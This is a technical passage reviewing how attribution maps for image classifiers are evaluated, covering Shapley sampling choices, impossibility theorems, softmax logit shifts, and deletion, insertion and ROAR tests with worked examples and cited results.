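In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) searched the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet to see how often a photograph has several regions that each suffice for the class. They divided each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and looked for minimal sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of VGG's original confidence when the rest were blurred or blanked. A picture of a goldfinch had three different regions that did so. About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the area. Grad-CAM maps led to a set that small for only about 50%.

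The paper's figures conflict on how often a photograph has several sufficient sets. In one table, photographs have an average of 1.56 to 1.87 sufficient sets with no patch in common, depending on the search method. In another, 79% to 87% of photographs have only one such set, which would put the average at about 1.2 or less.

When any one of several sets of image regions is enough for a network to classify an image, a single attribution map can hide the alternatives. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a study in which people predicted how a network would respond to partly covered versions of such images. A diagram of several sufficient sets raised their accuracy from 57% to 86%, while single heat maps made no significant difference.

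### Features that occur together

In the ear tag example, conditional sampling hid a region that the network used. When used to compute Shapley values, it can also give credit to a region that the network ignores. Suppose two features A and B always have the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the network's score is A. In a photograph, A and B might be neighbouring pixels of the yellow ear tag. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this example to compare two versions of the Shapley value. For A = B = 1, the table gives the results of both versions and adds those of single removals.

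| Method | A (used) | B (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature, conditional sampling | 0 | 0 |
| Remove one feature, marginal sampling | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value, conditional sampling | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value, marginal sampling | 0.5 | 0 |

Under conditional sampling, removing A has no effect, because B = 1 implies A = 1. Under marginal sampling, the replacement for A is 0 half the time, so the average score falls to 0.5. Removing B has no effect in either case.

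The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can become known. When both are unknown, the average score is 0.5. Under conditional sampling, the first feature to become known raises the score to 1, because knowing either feature determines the other, and the second adds nothing. Each feature therefore gets (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25, so B gets as much credit as A even though the model doesn't use B.

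Janzing and colleagues conclude that a feature can have a nonzero conditional Shapley value even if the function does not depend on it. This does not violate the Shapley axiom that gives zero to a player who contributes nothing, because the axiom applies to the average scores for each set of known features, and conditional sampling makes those scores depend on B.

The correlation need not be perfect. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, prove that marginal and conditional sampling agree when the features are independent. They also calculate how the two differ for a linear model with two normally distributed features. Under conditional sampling, learning feature i alone changes the average score by

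(xᵢ − μᵢ) × (βᵢ + βⱼ σᵢⱼ / Vᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i, μᵢ is its mean and Vᵢ is its variance. βᵢ and βⱼ are the model's weights for the two features, and σᵢⱼ is their covariance. Marginal sampling gives only (xᵢ − μᵢ) × βᵢ. If the model ignores feature i, βᵢ is zero, but the term with βⱼ remains whenever feature i is correlated with one the model uses. This matters a lot for photographs because neighbouring pixels are usually correlated.

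### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal sampling is right in principle because the classifier's inputs cause its output. If we observe that A is 1, we can infer that B is 1 too, but setting A to 1 does not change B, just as changing one pixel does not change its neighbours. To find the effect of an input, we should therefore set it and sample the others independently of its value.

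The original SHAP paper defined its values by conditional sampling and used marginal sampling as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation correct and the definition mistaken, so they reject attempts to improve SHAP by making its sampling more conditional.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. One of their examples is a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using data on 25,535 people. The model does not use body mass index, so marginal Shapley values give that feature zero, while conditional ones give it credit because it is correlated with features the model does use. Chen and colleagues suggest that this credit could reveal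 that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its designers had excluded.

They also trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the ranking by marginal Shapley value. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average.

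Conditional sampling worked better for learning about the world. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model to predict it. Such a model tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest, which may include the gene that affects the response. Conditional Shapley values divided the credit among the correlated genes, and so identified more of the 40.

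A faithful map has to describe the network, so marginal sampling is the better choice. Chen and colleagues agree that being true to the model is best for most uses of explanations. The main objection, which they attribute to Frye and colleagues (2019), is that marginal sampling tests the model on "impossible data points". In the example, it runs the network with A = 0 and B = 1, which never occur together. Blücher and colleagues add that such inputs make the attributions less reliable and expose them to simple adversarial attacks.

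The main question is whether a network's behaviour on impossible inputs matters. The functions A, B, A × B and max(A, B) give the same score for every input that occurs. Conditional sampling uses only such inputs, so it gives all four functions the same attributions, whereas marginal sampling distinguishes them. The differences between the functions matter only when one of A and B is present without the other, as when a polar bear stands on grass instead of snow. People who look for shortcuts worry about exactly such cases. But marginal sampling might paste a square of bookshelf into the snow, and the network's response to that may be a poor guide to its response to grass.

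*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a decomposition that combines the marginal and conditional versions. Sarpong and Commey consider the choice between them a modelling assumption that every study should report.

### The impossibility theorems

Marginal sampling does not make Shapley values informative about every aspect of a network's behaviour. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer from an attribution about small changes to the input. If one feature of this image increased a little, would the score rise, fall or stay the same? Their theorems apply to methods with two properties:

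- Completeness: the attributions of all features add up to the score for the image minus the average score for a baseline.
- Linearity: if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image, and multiplies this average by the difference between the two images.

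The theorems need two further assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user asks about, as a black image normally does. The class of possible models must include certain functions made of straight pieces. Reasonably large networks whose layers set negative values to zero meet this second condition.

Under these assumptions, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the image. The three networks below, whose only input is the brightness of one pixel, show why. Each has a score of 0 at the baseline brightness of 0 and a score of 0.8 at the real brightness of 0.8.

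| Score as brightness increases from 0 | Attribution | Effect of slightly more brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0.8 | Score rises |
| Rises to 1 at brightness 0.5, then falls | 0.8 | Score falls |
| Rises to 0.8 at brightness 0.5, then stays level | 0.8 | None |

With a single feature, completeness forces the attribution to be 0.8 in every case, so a user who sees only this number cannot tell which network produced it. Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for a test that uses the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour. Each kind has a model on which the test is least likely to be right. The probabilities of being right on these two models add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

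The problem arises on average as well as in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues considered simple models of the form a·xⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs in at least a quarter of the models.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In the table, 0.8 correctly describes how the effect of the real pixel differs from that of a black one, and is wrong only about the effect of small changes. The theorems are also consistent with the guarantee for ignored features, because integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values still give zero to a feature that the function ignores everywhere. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both requirements of the theorem, which shows how little a user can infer from them about nearby behaviour. Sarpong and Commey are therefore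 wrong to summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

Prediction difference analysis is not complete, so the theorems do not cover it, but it has the same weakness. When a function depends on only one feature, the score minus its average over marginal fillings equals the marginal Shapley value, so similar counterexamples apply.

Bilodeau and colleagues also checked whether trained networks are as hard to interpret as the theory allows. In 2022 they trained ten convolutional networks on each of three image collections: handwritten digits, items of clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They took 20 test images per collection and varied the brightness of a sample of ten pixels by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether the attributions predicted the direction of the network's response and whether the response was substantial. SHAP,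 integrated gradients, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, were all close to random guessing. With tabular data, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better.

The image experiment is weaker evidence against attribution maps than it seems. It scores individual pixels, but people read maps by region, and the SHAP software used in the experiment blocks out groups of pixels. A map could fail this test and still mark the right part of the image.

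Some methods do come with guarantees. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether the score is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes are small enough. For larger changes, they recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Suppose the score changes by at most L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect larger than ε from changes of up to δ. With n random changes, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

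1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect an effect 92% of the time. Detecting the effect of a ten-pixel watermark is much harder, because the effect may appear only for certain combinations of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% would take roughly 20,000 runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. They expect that more efficient tests exist for networks with more structure, but it is not yet known which of these tests come with guarantees. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the network and then testing that directly.

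### Logits that change without changing the prediction

The theorems above take the class score as given, but the choice between logits and probabilities causes a problem of its own. The softmax computes the probability of class i from the logits z as

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same number g to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g), so the probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that g can be any function of the image. If we added 100 times the brightness of the top left pixel to every logit of a cat classifier, it would make the same predictions with the same confidence for every image, but that pixel would dominate its logit gradients. Standard training doesn't prevent this, because its objective depends on the logits only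 through the probabilities.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters a 19-layer VGG network in this way. Heat maps for the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner regardless of class, while the maps for its probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) adds that two ordinary training runs could produce such a pair of networks by accident.

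Removal methods have the same problem. For the altered cat classifier, a logit map from prediction difference analysis marks the top left pixel, but the pixel's weight of evidence is zero. The pixel affects the logits but not the probabilities, and the guarantee of zero applies only to pixels that don't affect the score being explained. This makes it harder to tell from a logit map why a network recognised an elephant, since the map may include regions that raise the logits of all classes equally. Subtracting the mean logit from each logit would cancel g and remove this ambiguity.

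It is then puzzling that the logit gradients of ordinary networks look meaningful at all. Mathematically, we can treat a logit as a measure of how typical the image is of its class. Its gradient then shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class, rather than what separates this class from the others. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the gradients look meaningful because training happens to make this implicit model of images fairly accurate.

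To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that made the implicit model fit real images better. The gradients became more structured and worked better as explanations, while worsening the fit had the opposite effect. But the better fit also lowered the network's accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%, so gradient maps can improve while the network gets worse at classifying.

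The same reasoning applies to tests that delete pixels and record the change in the logit. On this reading, such a test measures how much less typical of the class the image has become, rather than how the network's decision changes. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy. But probabilities also have a drawback, since they barely changed when the zebra's head was removed.

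## Tests that delete the highlighted regions

The theorems cover whole classes of networks, so they don't show whether the map for a particular photograph ranks its regions correctly. Deletion tests are meant to measure this by removing regions from the image one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracking the class score. If the score depends on the highest-ranked regions, it should fall early.

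### Deletion, insertion and average drop

The first such test used black-and-white images, where removing a pixel meant flipping it to the other colour, and researchers still call the procedure pixel flipping. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) adapted it to colour photographs. *RISE* (2018) proposed two measures that are now standard. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as the test removes regions. The insertion score is the area under the corresponding curve as it adds regions, in the same order, to a blank or blurred picture. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

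Suppose we divide a photograph into four regions of equal size and remove them in the order of the map, then in a random order:

| Share of the image removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, map's order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2875 |
| Probability, random order | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4625 |

The area consists of four strips, each a quarter wide and as high as the average of the probabilities at its two ends:

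¼ × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.2875

The map does better here, because the probability stays high for longer in the random order.

Papers differ in how they turn the curve into a number. The 2015 paper used the average fall from the starting probability, where higher is better, which gives 0.58 for the map and 0.44 for the random order. *Learn to Rank* averages the probabilities after each removal, so a lower number is better, and the map gets 0.175 and the random order 0.35. This average is almost the same as the area of the strips when there are hundreds of small steps, but very different when there are only four.

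If deletion and insertion use the same filling, deleting regions in one order produces the same pictures as inserting them in the reverse order. For example, a picture with one region removed is identical to a picture with every other region restored. Since the reverse of a random order is also random, the areas under the deletion and insertion curves for a random order must be equal on average.

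Both measures depend only on the order in which a map ranks the regions, so they cannot detect a map that ranks the regions correctly but gives them the wrong relative weights.

Average drop does use the proportions. It scales the map's numbers to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies the image by them, and runs the network once on the result. If p is the original probability and q the new one, the drop is

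max(0, p − q) / p

A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is a drop of 33%, and a smaller drop is better. As we saw earlier, a map that marks the whole image gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues tested a less obvious trick on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. They used a map that set every pixel to 0.5, except for one at 0 and one at 1. This map contains no information about the network, yet its average drop was comparable to that of real methods, presumably because it only dims the photograph.

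### Damage to the image

The main objection to these tests is that removing a region both takes away evidence and produces an off-distribution image, one unlike those the network was trained on. The score may fall for either reason.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the network from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and accuracy rose to 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained enough information to classify most of the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

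The amount of damage also depends on the pattern of removal. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added a random order to a pixel-flipping comparison and found that isolated pixels lower the score apart from any loss of information. Mucsányi and colleagues also note that random removal can confuse a network more than orderly removal does. This is a problem because a random order is the usual control. When a map highlights one compact region, the test deletes a compact patch, while the random order deletes specks across the whole image. If the specks do more damage, a faithful map can score worse than the control.

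Scattered maps can benefit from the same effect. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared three methods on two networks and found that integrated gradients produced by far the steepest initial fall, after which the curve levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, in which small changes to an image mislead a network. Occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation did not have this problem. A steep early fall may therefore mean that the map highlights pixels where the network is easy to disturb, not necessarily those that supported its original answer.

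### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied how blacked-out regions affect networks' predictions. In one example, ResNet-50 misclassified a photograph of a flatworm whether they blacked out the most important patches, the least important ones or a random selection. With random patches blacked out, it labelled the image "crossword puzzle", which the black squares resemble.

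They repeated this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, removing 16 × 16 pixel squares. When they blacked out half of the squares at random, the predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. When they blacked out a quarter, most of the new predictions were unrelated to the original class. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least important squares first. In a deletion test, these changes would count in favour of whichever map had chosen the squares.

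Removal is cleaner with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its attention layers can combine any set of tokens, so testers can drop the tokens of the removed patches and run the network on the rest. A convolutional network slides its filters across a complete grid of pixels, so it needs some value at every position.

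Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a transformer of similar size. When they dropped tokens, ViT-S kept its original predictions even after losing large parts of the image. When a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. The comparison varies both the type of network and how regions are removed, so dropping tokens may not explain the whole difference. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers also lost accuracy more slowly than convolutional networks when large regions were masked.

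The bias can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues tested four sets of maps on a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S: LIME maps for the network itself, LIME maps for a copy trained from a different random start, LIME maps for the other type of network, and random maps. On ResNet-50, deleting the highlighted regions changed the predictions at about the same rate for all four sets, so the network's own maps did no better than random ones. On ViT-S, deletion changed the most predictions with the network's own maps, followed by its copy's maps, and changed few with the ResNet maps or the random maps.

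Flaws in the maps may partly explain the poor result for ResNet-50, because LIME also removes regions to make its maps. When Jain and colleagues made LIME maps for ResNet-50 using eight different colours to fill the removed regions, the maps agreed with one another barely more than random maps would.

Jain and colleagues then trained a new ResNet with half of the patches blacked out at random during training. The deletion test now distinguished the four sets, and the network's own maps did best. This works well for someone who hasn't trained a network yet, but it doesn't explain the decisions of a network already in use.

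### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues propose a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They make a map for every training and test image and replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then train new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the new networks are much less accurate, the maps highlighted pixels that mattered.

An experiment on a small artificial dataset shows why retraining can help. Each data point had 16 features, only four of which were informative. Hooker and colleagues removed the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the informative features had been removed first. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left.

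They applied ROAR to three photograph collections and 18 ways of making a map, training five networks for each setting. They also ran the opposite test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. The table shows the percentage of photographs classified correctly for some of the ImageNet results. The random ranking and the edge filter are controls that don't use the network. SmoothGrad-Squared is SmoothGrad with the gradients squared before averaging.

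| Ranking of pixels | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 71.03 |

Hooker and colleagues concluded from the removal results that gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation are no better than a random ranking. But the six maps rank in exactly opposite orders in the two columns. Hooker and colleagues consider keeping pixels the easier task and therefore a poor way to distinguish between methods.

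The finding that the three methods do no better than chance depends partly on ranking negative values last. Removing the top 90% of a gradient map leaves the lowest 10%, and these pixels have strongly negative values rather than values near zero. Both ends of the ranking may therefore contain pixels that matter. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values before ranking them, so that only their size counted, guided backpropagation improved by 8.43 points at 90% removal, and all three methods slightly outperformed the random ranking.

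A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one that the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, however, the map may still be right. For example, a faithful map for the network that recognises polar bears by the snow marks the snow, which ROAR then removes. The new network learns to recognise the bears themselves and is just as accurate, so the faithful map scores badly. ROAR would fail in this way on the shortcuts that people hope to find with maps.

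The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map outlines birds well, ROAR replaces each bird with a bird-shaped grey patch, and the new network can learn to recognise that shape.

Retraining also affects how much the pattern of removal matters. A new network can learn to fill in scattered gaps from the neighbouring pixels, but it has less information to use when a whole object is missing. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two most successful methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and the similar VarGrad, tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested this idea on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Its method did slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, but the difference disappeared after the researchers smoothed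 its maps, even though smoothing adds no information about the network.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) links the bias to a map's total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. It also finds that ROAR's results depend partly on the structure of the data, regardless of the quality of the network or the map. The paper warns against ranking attribution methods by ROAR alone and recommends reporting total variation with the result.

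### The choice of filling

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so other researchers have looked for fillings that do less damage. But these may also hide less, as conditional sampling did with the ear tag. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring the removed segments of a photograph. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the network than using any single colour for all of them. The difference grew as the segments became smaller, because a small segment is often nearly one colour already.

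*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduces ROAD ("remove and debias"), which fills each removed pixel with a blend of its neighbours plus some noise and doesn't retrain the network. To test whether retraining matters, the researchers ranked eight attribution methods with and without it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first, where 1 means identical rankings. Retraining therefore seems mostly unnecessary with this way of filling pixels. The agreement doesn't show that either ranking is right, however, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* extends its warning to ROAD.

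ROAD does give low scores to some worthless maps. Domeniconi and colleagues used a version that removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels and measures how much higher the probability is after removing the least relevant pixels than after removing the most relevant. The nearly uniform map that did well on average drop scored low on this test, and so did a random map.

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) studied how the filling used for deleted regions affects the ranking of attribution methods. Fillings range from the average colour to content painted in by a generative model, and pixel-flipping tests with different fillings produced contradictory rankings. The rankings also depended on whether the most or the least relevant regions were removed first. The researchers propose subtracting the area under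 the curve for one removal order from the area for the other, and report that this gave consistent rankings across 40 fillings.

The subtraction helps because a harsh filling lowers both curves and a mild one raises both, so much of the effect cancels. A random order scores zero on average with any filling, because its reverse is also a random order. If all the fillings share a bias, though, the rankings can agree across fillings and still be wrong.

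*F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the network on images with random parts masked, so the masking does not depend on any map. When testing a map, it limits the masking to what the network has learned to handle. To check the measure, the researchers made an attribution method worse in steps by adding more and more random changes, so they knew the correct ranking of the versions. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier measures did on images, time series and text. This shows that F-Fidelity can detect noise in a map, but it may not detect other kinds of errors that real methods make, such as outlining the object whatever the network does.

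### How far the tests agree

If several tests all measure faithfulness, they should mostly give the same maps the best scores. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using a convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 86% accuracy. They made maps with four attribution methods and an edge detector. They scored them by pixel flipping in both orders, and by the correlation between each pixel's number and the change in the class probability after replacing that pixel alone. They replaced pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

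They ranked the five kinds of map separately for each photograph and measured how well the rankings agreed. Their statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if the rankings are all the same and 0 if they agree no better than chance. The highest value was 0.48, below the 0.65 they considered acceptable. The tests did not seem to measure the same property, and details such as what filled the deleted regions significantly affected the scores.

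Some of this disagreement may be real, since one method could be more faithful on frogs and another on trucks. But the disagreement means that a method's good average over a dataset is weak evidence about its map for the next photograph, which is the map a user cares about.

The disagreement between deletion and insertion can be large. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) averaged both scores over 100 ImageNet photographs:

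| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| LRP | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 |

The two methods that did best on insertion did worst on deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) offers an explanation. Sharp maps do better on deletion because removing the few pixels they highlight destroys the evidence. Spread-out maps do better on insertion, which starts from an image with no content, because they restore more of the secondary information that the network needs. RISE's large random masks produce spread-out maps.

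*Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion because the altered images stay closer to the original. This is true of the first steps, but the full curve continues until the whole image has been removed. The preference also benefits the paper's own method, which did best on deletion.

More recent comparisons have not resolved the disagreement. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examined ten measures and five attribution methods on three collections of satellite and aerial images, and concluded that faithfulness measures share the problems of attribution methods that remove regions, including dependence on what fills the removed region. Domeniconi and colleagues tested several measures on artificial images for which the correct answers were known, and average drop correlated least with those answers.

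### A case from plant pathology

In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, and it classified 99.52% of the test images correctly. All the photographs had a uniform background, so they wanted to know whether the network was using the leaf or the background. The Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps they show peak on the leaf. They then ran deletion and insertion tests on 200 images, with a random order as the control.

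| Test | The two maps | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.932 and 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.356 and 0.340 | 0.225 |

Both maps do better than the random order on insertion and worse on deletion. Mandal and colleagues explain the deletion result by noting that the leaf fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease all over, so plenty of evidence can remain after a compact region is deleted. They conclude that insertion and average drop are the more informative measures for these images, and that the marked region contains the evidence the network uses.

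Their explanation, a form of saturation, is plausible but incomplete. Removing the same number of pixels at random also leaves most of the leaf visible, so if saturation were the only cause, we would expect a tie. The random order probably won because specks all over the leaf do more damage than a single hole. Scattered replacement pixels look much like noise, and a separate experiment in the study gives this explanation some indirect support, since the network coped well with blurred photographs but badly with noisy ones. Its accuracy was still above 90% at the fourth of five levels of blur, but fell to 67.33% at the third level of noise.

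If both tests used the same filling, the random order should have about the same area in each, but its area is 0.902 for insertion and 0.225 for deletion. The two tests must have differed in something besides direction, most likely the filling, although the paper mentions only a blurred background picture. If insertion started from a blurred leaf, the network may have recognised the disease before any region was restored. That would explain why a random order scored 0.902, a score the maps could raise by less than 0.1.

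The insertion result is therefore weak evidence for the maps, and the deletion result is weak evidence against them. A better control would remove patches of the same size and shape as the marked regions, for example by using the map of a different photograph. If the photograph's own map then did better than the borrowed one, neither the compact shape nor the filling could explain the difference. Average drop was 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++, but this adds little because the measure favours the broader maps, as it did in the sign language study.

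### Searching for the best score

Most attribution methods were not designed to do well on deletion tests, but several methods from 2026 optimize for the test directly by searching for the order of regions that gives the best deletion curve.

The simplest way to rank the regions is a greedy search. It divides the image into perhaps 64 regions, shows the network each region alone, and keeps the one with the highest class score. It then tries adding each of the remaining 63, keeps the best, and continues until it has ranked them all. This takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs of the network. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, reduce the number of runs by discarding unpromising regions early and comparing only a small group of candidates at a time. The number then grows in proportion to the number of regions instead of its square. They report results almost as good as those of the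 greedy search.

Many of these searches reward a set of regions both for supporting the class when shown alone and for weakening it when removed. If G(X) is the class score with only the set X visible, and U is the set of all regions, the objective is

F(X) = G(X) + G(U) − G(U without X)

Earlier work justified greedy search with a classical theorem, which guarantees a good result if each region adds less to the objective F the more regions are already present. *PhaseWin* proves that F cannot meet this condition except in trivial cases. F(X) and F(U without X) always add up to 2G(U), so adding a region to the empty set raises F by exactly as much as adding it to the set of all other regions. If a region's gain could only shrink as the set grew, it would therefore have to be the same for every set, and F would be a plain sum over regions. Greedy search may still work well, but it needs a different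 justification.

A greedy search can also miss regions that matter only in combination. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which looks for a whole fixed-size set of regions at once. It tries many random sets, keeps the best, and makes the regions in them more likely to appear in the next round. In one example, a language model with image input wrongly answered "yes" to a question about a picture. Starting the greedy search from a set found by TRACE raised the insertion area from 0.772 to 0.889.

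*Learn to Rank* trains a second network to produce the map in a single run. Sorting the regions makes training difficult, because small changes in the map's values usually leave the order unchanged but occasionally change it abruptly. The method therefore uses a soft ranking, in which each region belongs partly to several ranks. The areas under the deletion and insertion curves then change smoothly, so training can adjust the map to improve them. The researchers rank regions instead of pixels and vary the grid during training, partly to stop the second network from exploiting artefacts at the level of single pixels. The need for this precaution suggests that a map's score can improve without the map finding the regions that the classifier uses.

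Search methods naturally do well on deletion and insertion tests. Their gains show that there are better orders for deleting or inserting regions than the ones other methods find, and each result is a fact about the network. If a search finds ten regions that keep the class score high when everything else is blurred, those regions are enough when the filling is blur. A search is reasonable for someone who wants exactly this kind of explanation.

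The gains are not evidence that the test measures faithfulness, because the method and the test share the same assumptions. There are about 150 billion ways to choose ten regions out of 64, and some of these sets may score high because of how the network reacts to the filling or to the edges of the gaps. The more thoroughly a method searches, the more likely it is to find such sets. A map computed without using the test score doesn't have this advantage, so a search method's higher insertion score doesn't establish that its map is more faithful to the network's decision about the intact photograph.

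Even a perfect score can leave the map partly wrong. Take the farm classifier that gives 4 points if either the ear tag or the head is visible and ignores the body:

| Order | Scores during insertion | Scores during deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, head, body | 0, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| Tag, body, head | 0, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 0 |
| Head, tag, body | 0, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 0, 0 |

All three orders get a perfect score on the insertion test, although the second ranks the unused body above the head. The deletion test detects this error. If the classifier needed both the tag and the head, deletion would miss the error and insertion would detect it, so a search for such errors should use both tests. The first and third orders remain tied even when both are used.

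Searching for the explanation with the best deletion score is less circular if the network has learned to handle missing content. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), researchers fine-tuned a language model with some of its input words masked, which did not lower its performance on any of 16 datasets, and then searched for the explanations with the best deletion scores. Because the model was trained with masked words, a change in its output is more likely to reflect the missing word than the mask. The same approach should work for images, since Jain and colleagues made the deletion test informative for a ResNet by training it with missing patches. If the network can't be retrained, a researcher could at least search with one way of filling the deleted regions and score the result with others.

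## Tests that alter the network or the image

Deletion tests alter the image and track the class score, whereas the tests in this section alter the network or the image and track the map. A map should change when what the network has learned changes, and it should stay the same when the network's behaviour stays the same. Researchers can check both requirements without knowing which regions the network uses, so they can run these tests on photographs, where those regions are unknown.

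### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the first demand by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers. They randomized Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps, from the layers nearest the output back to the first layer. After each step they made a new map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map. In a separate test they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also tested smaller networks for handwritten digits and items of clothing.

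They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two are rank correlations, which check whether both maps rank the pixels in the same order. One uses signed values, and the other uses absolute values, which treat evidence for and against the class alike. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the average, variation and pattern of small matching patches in the two maps. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in the maps.

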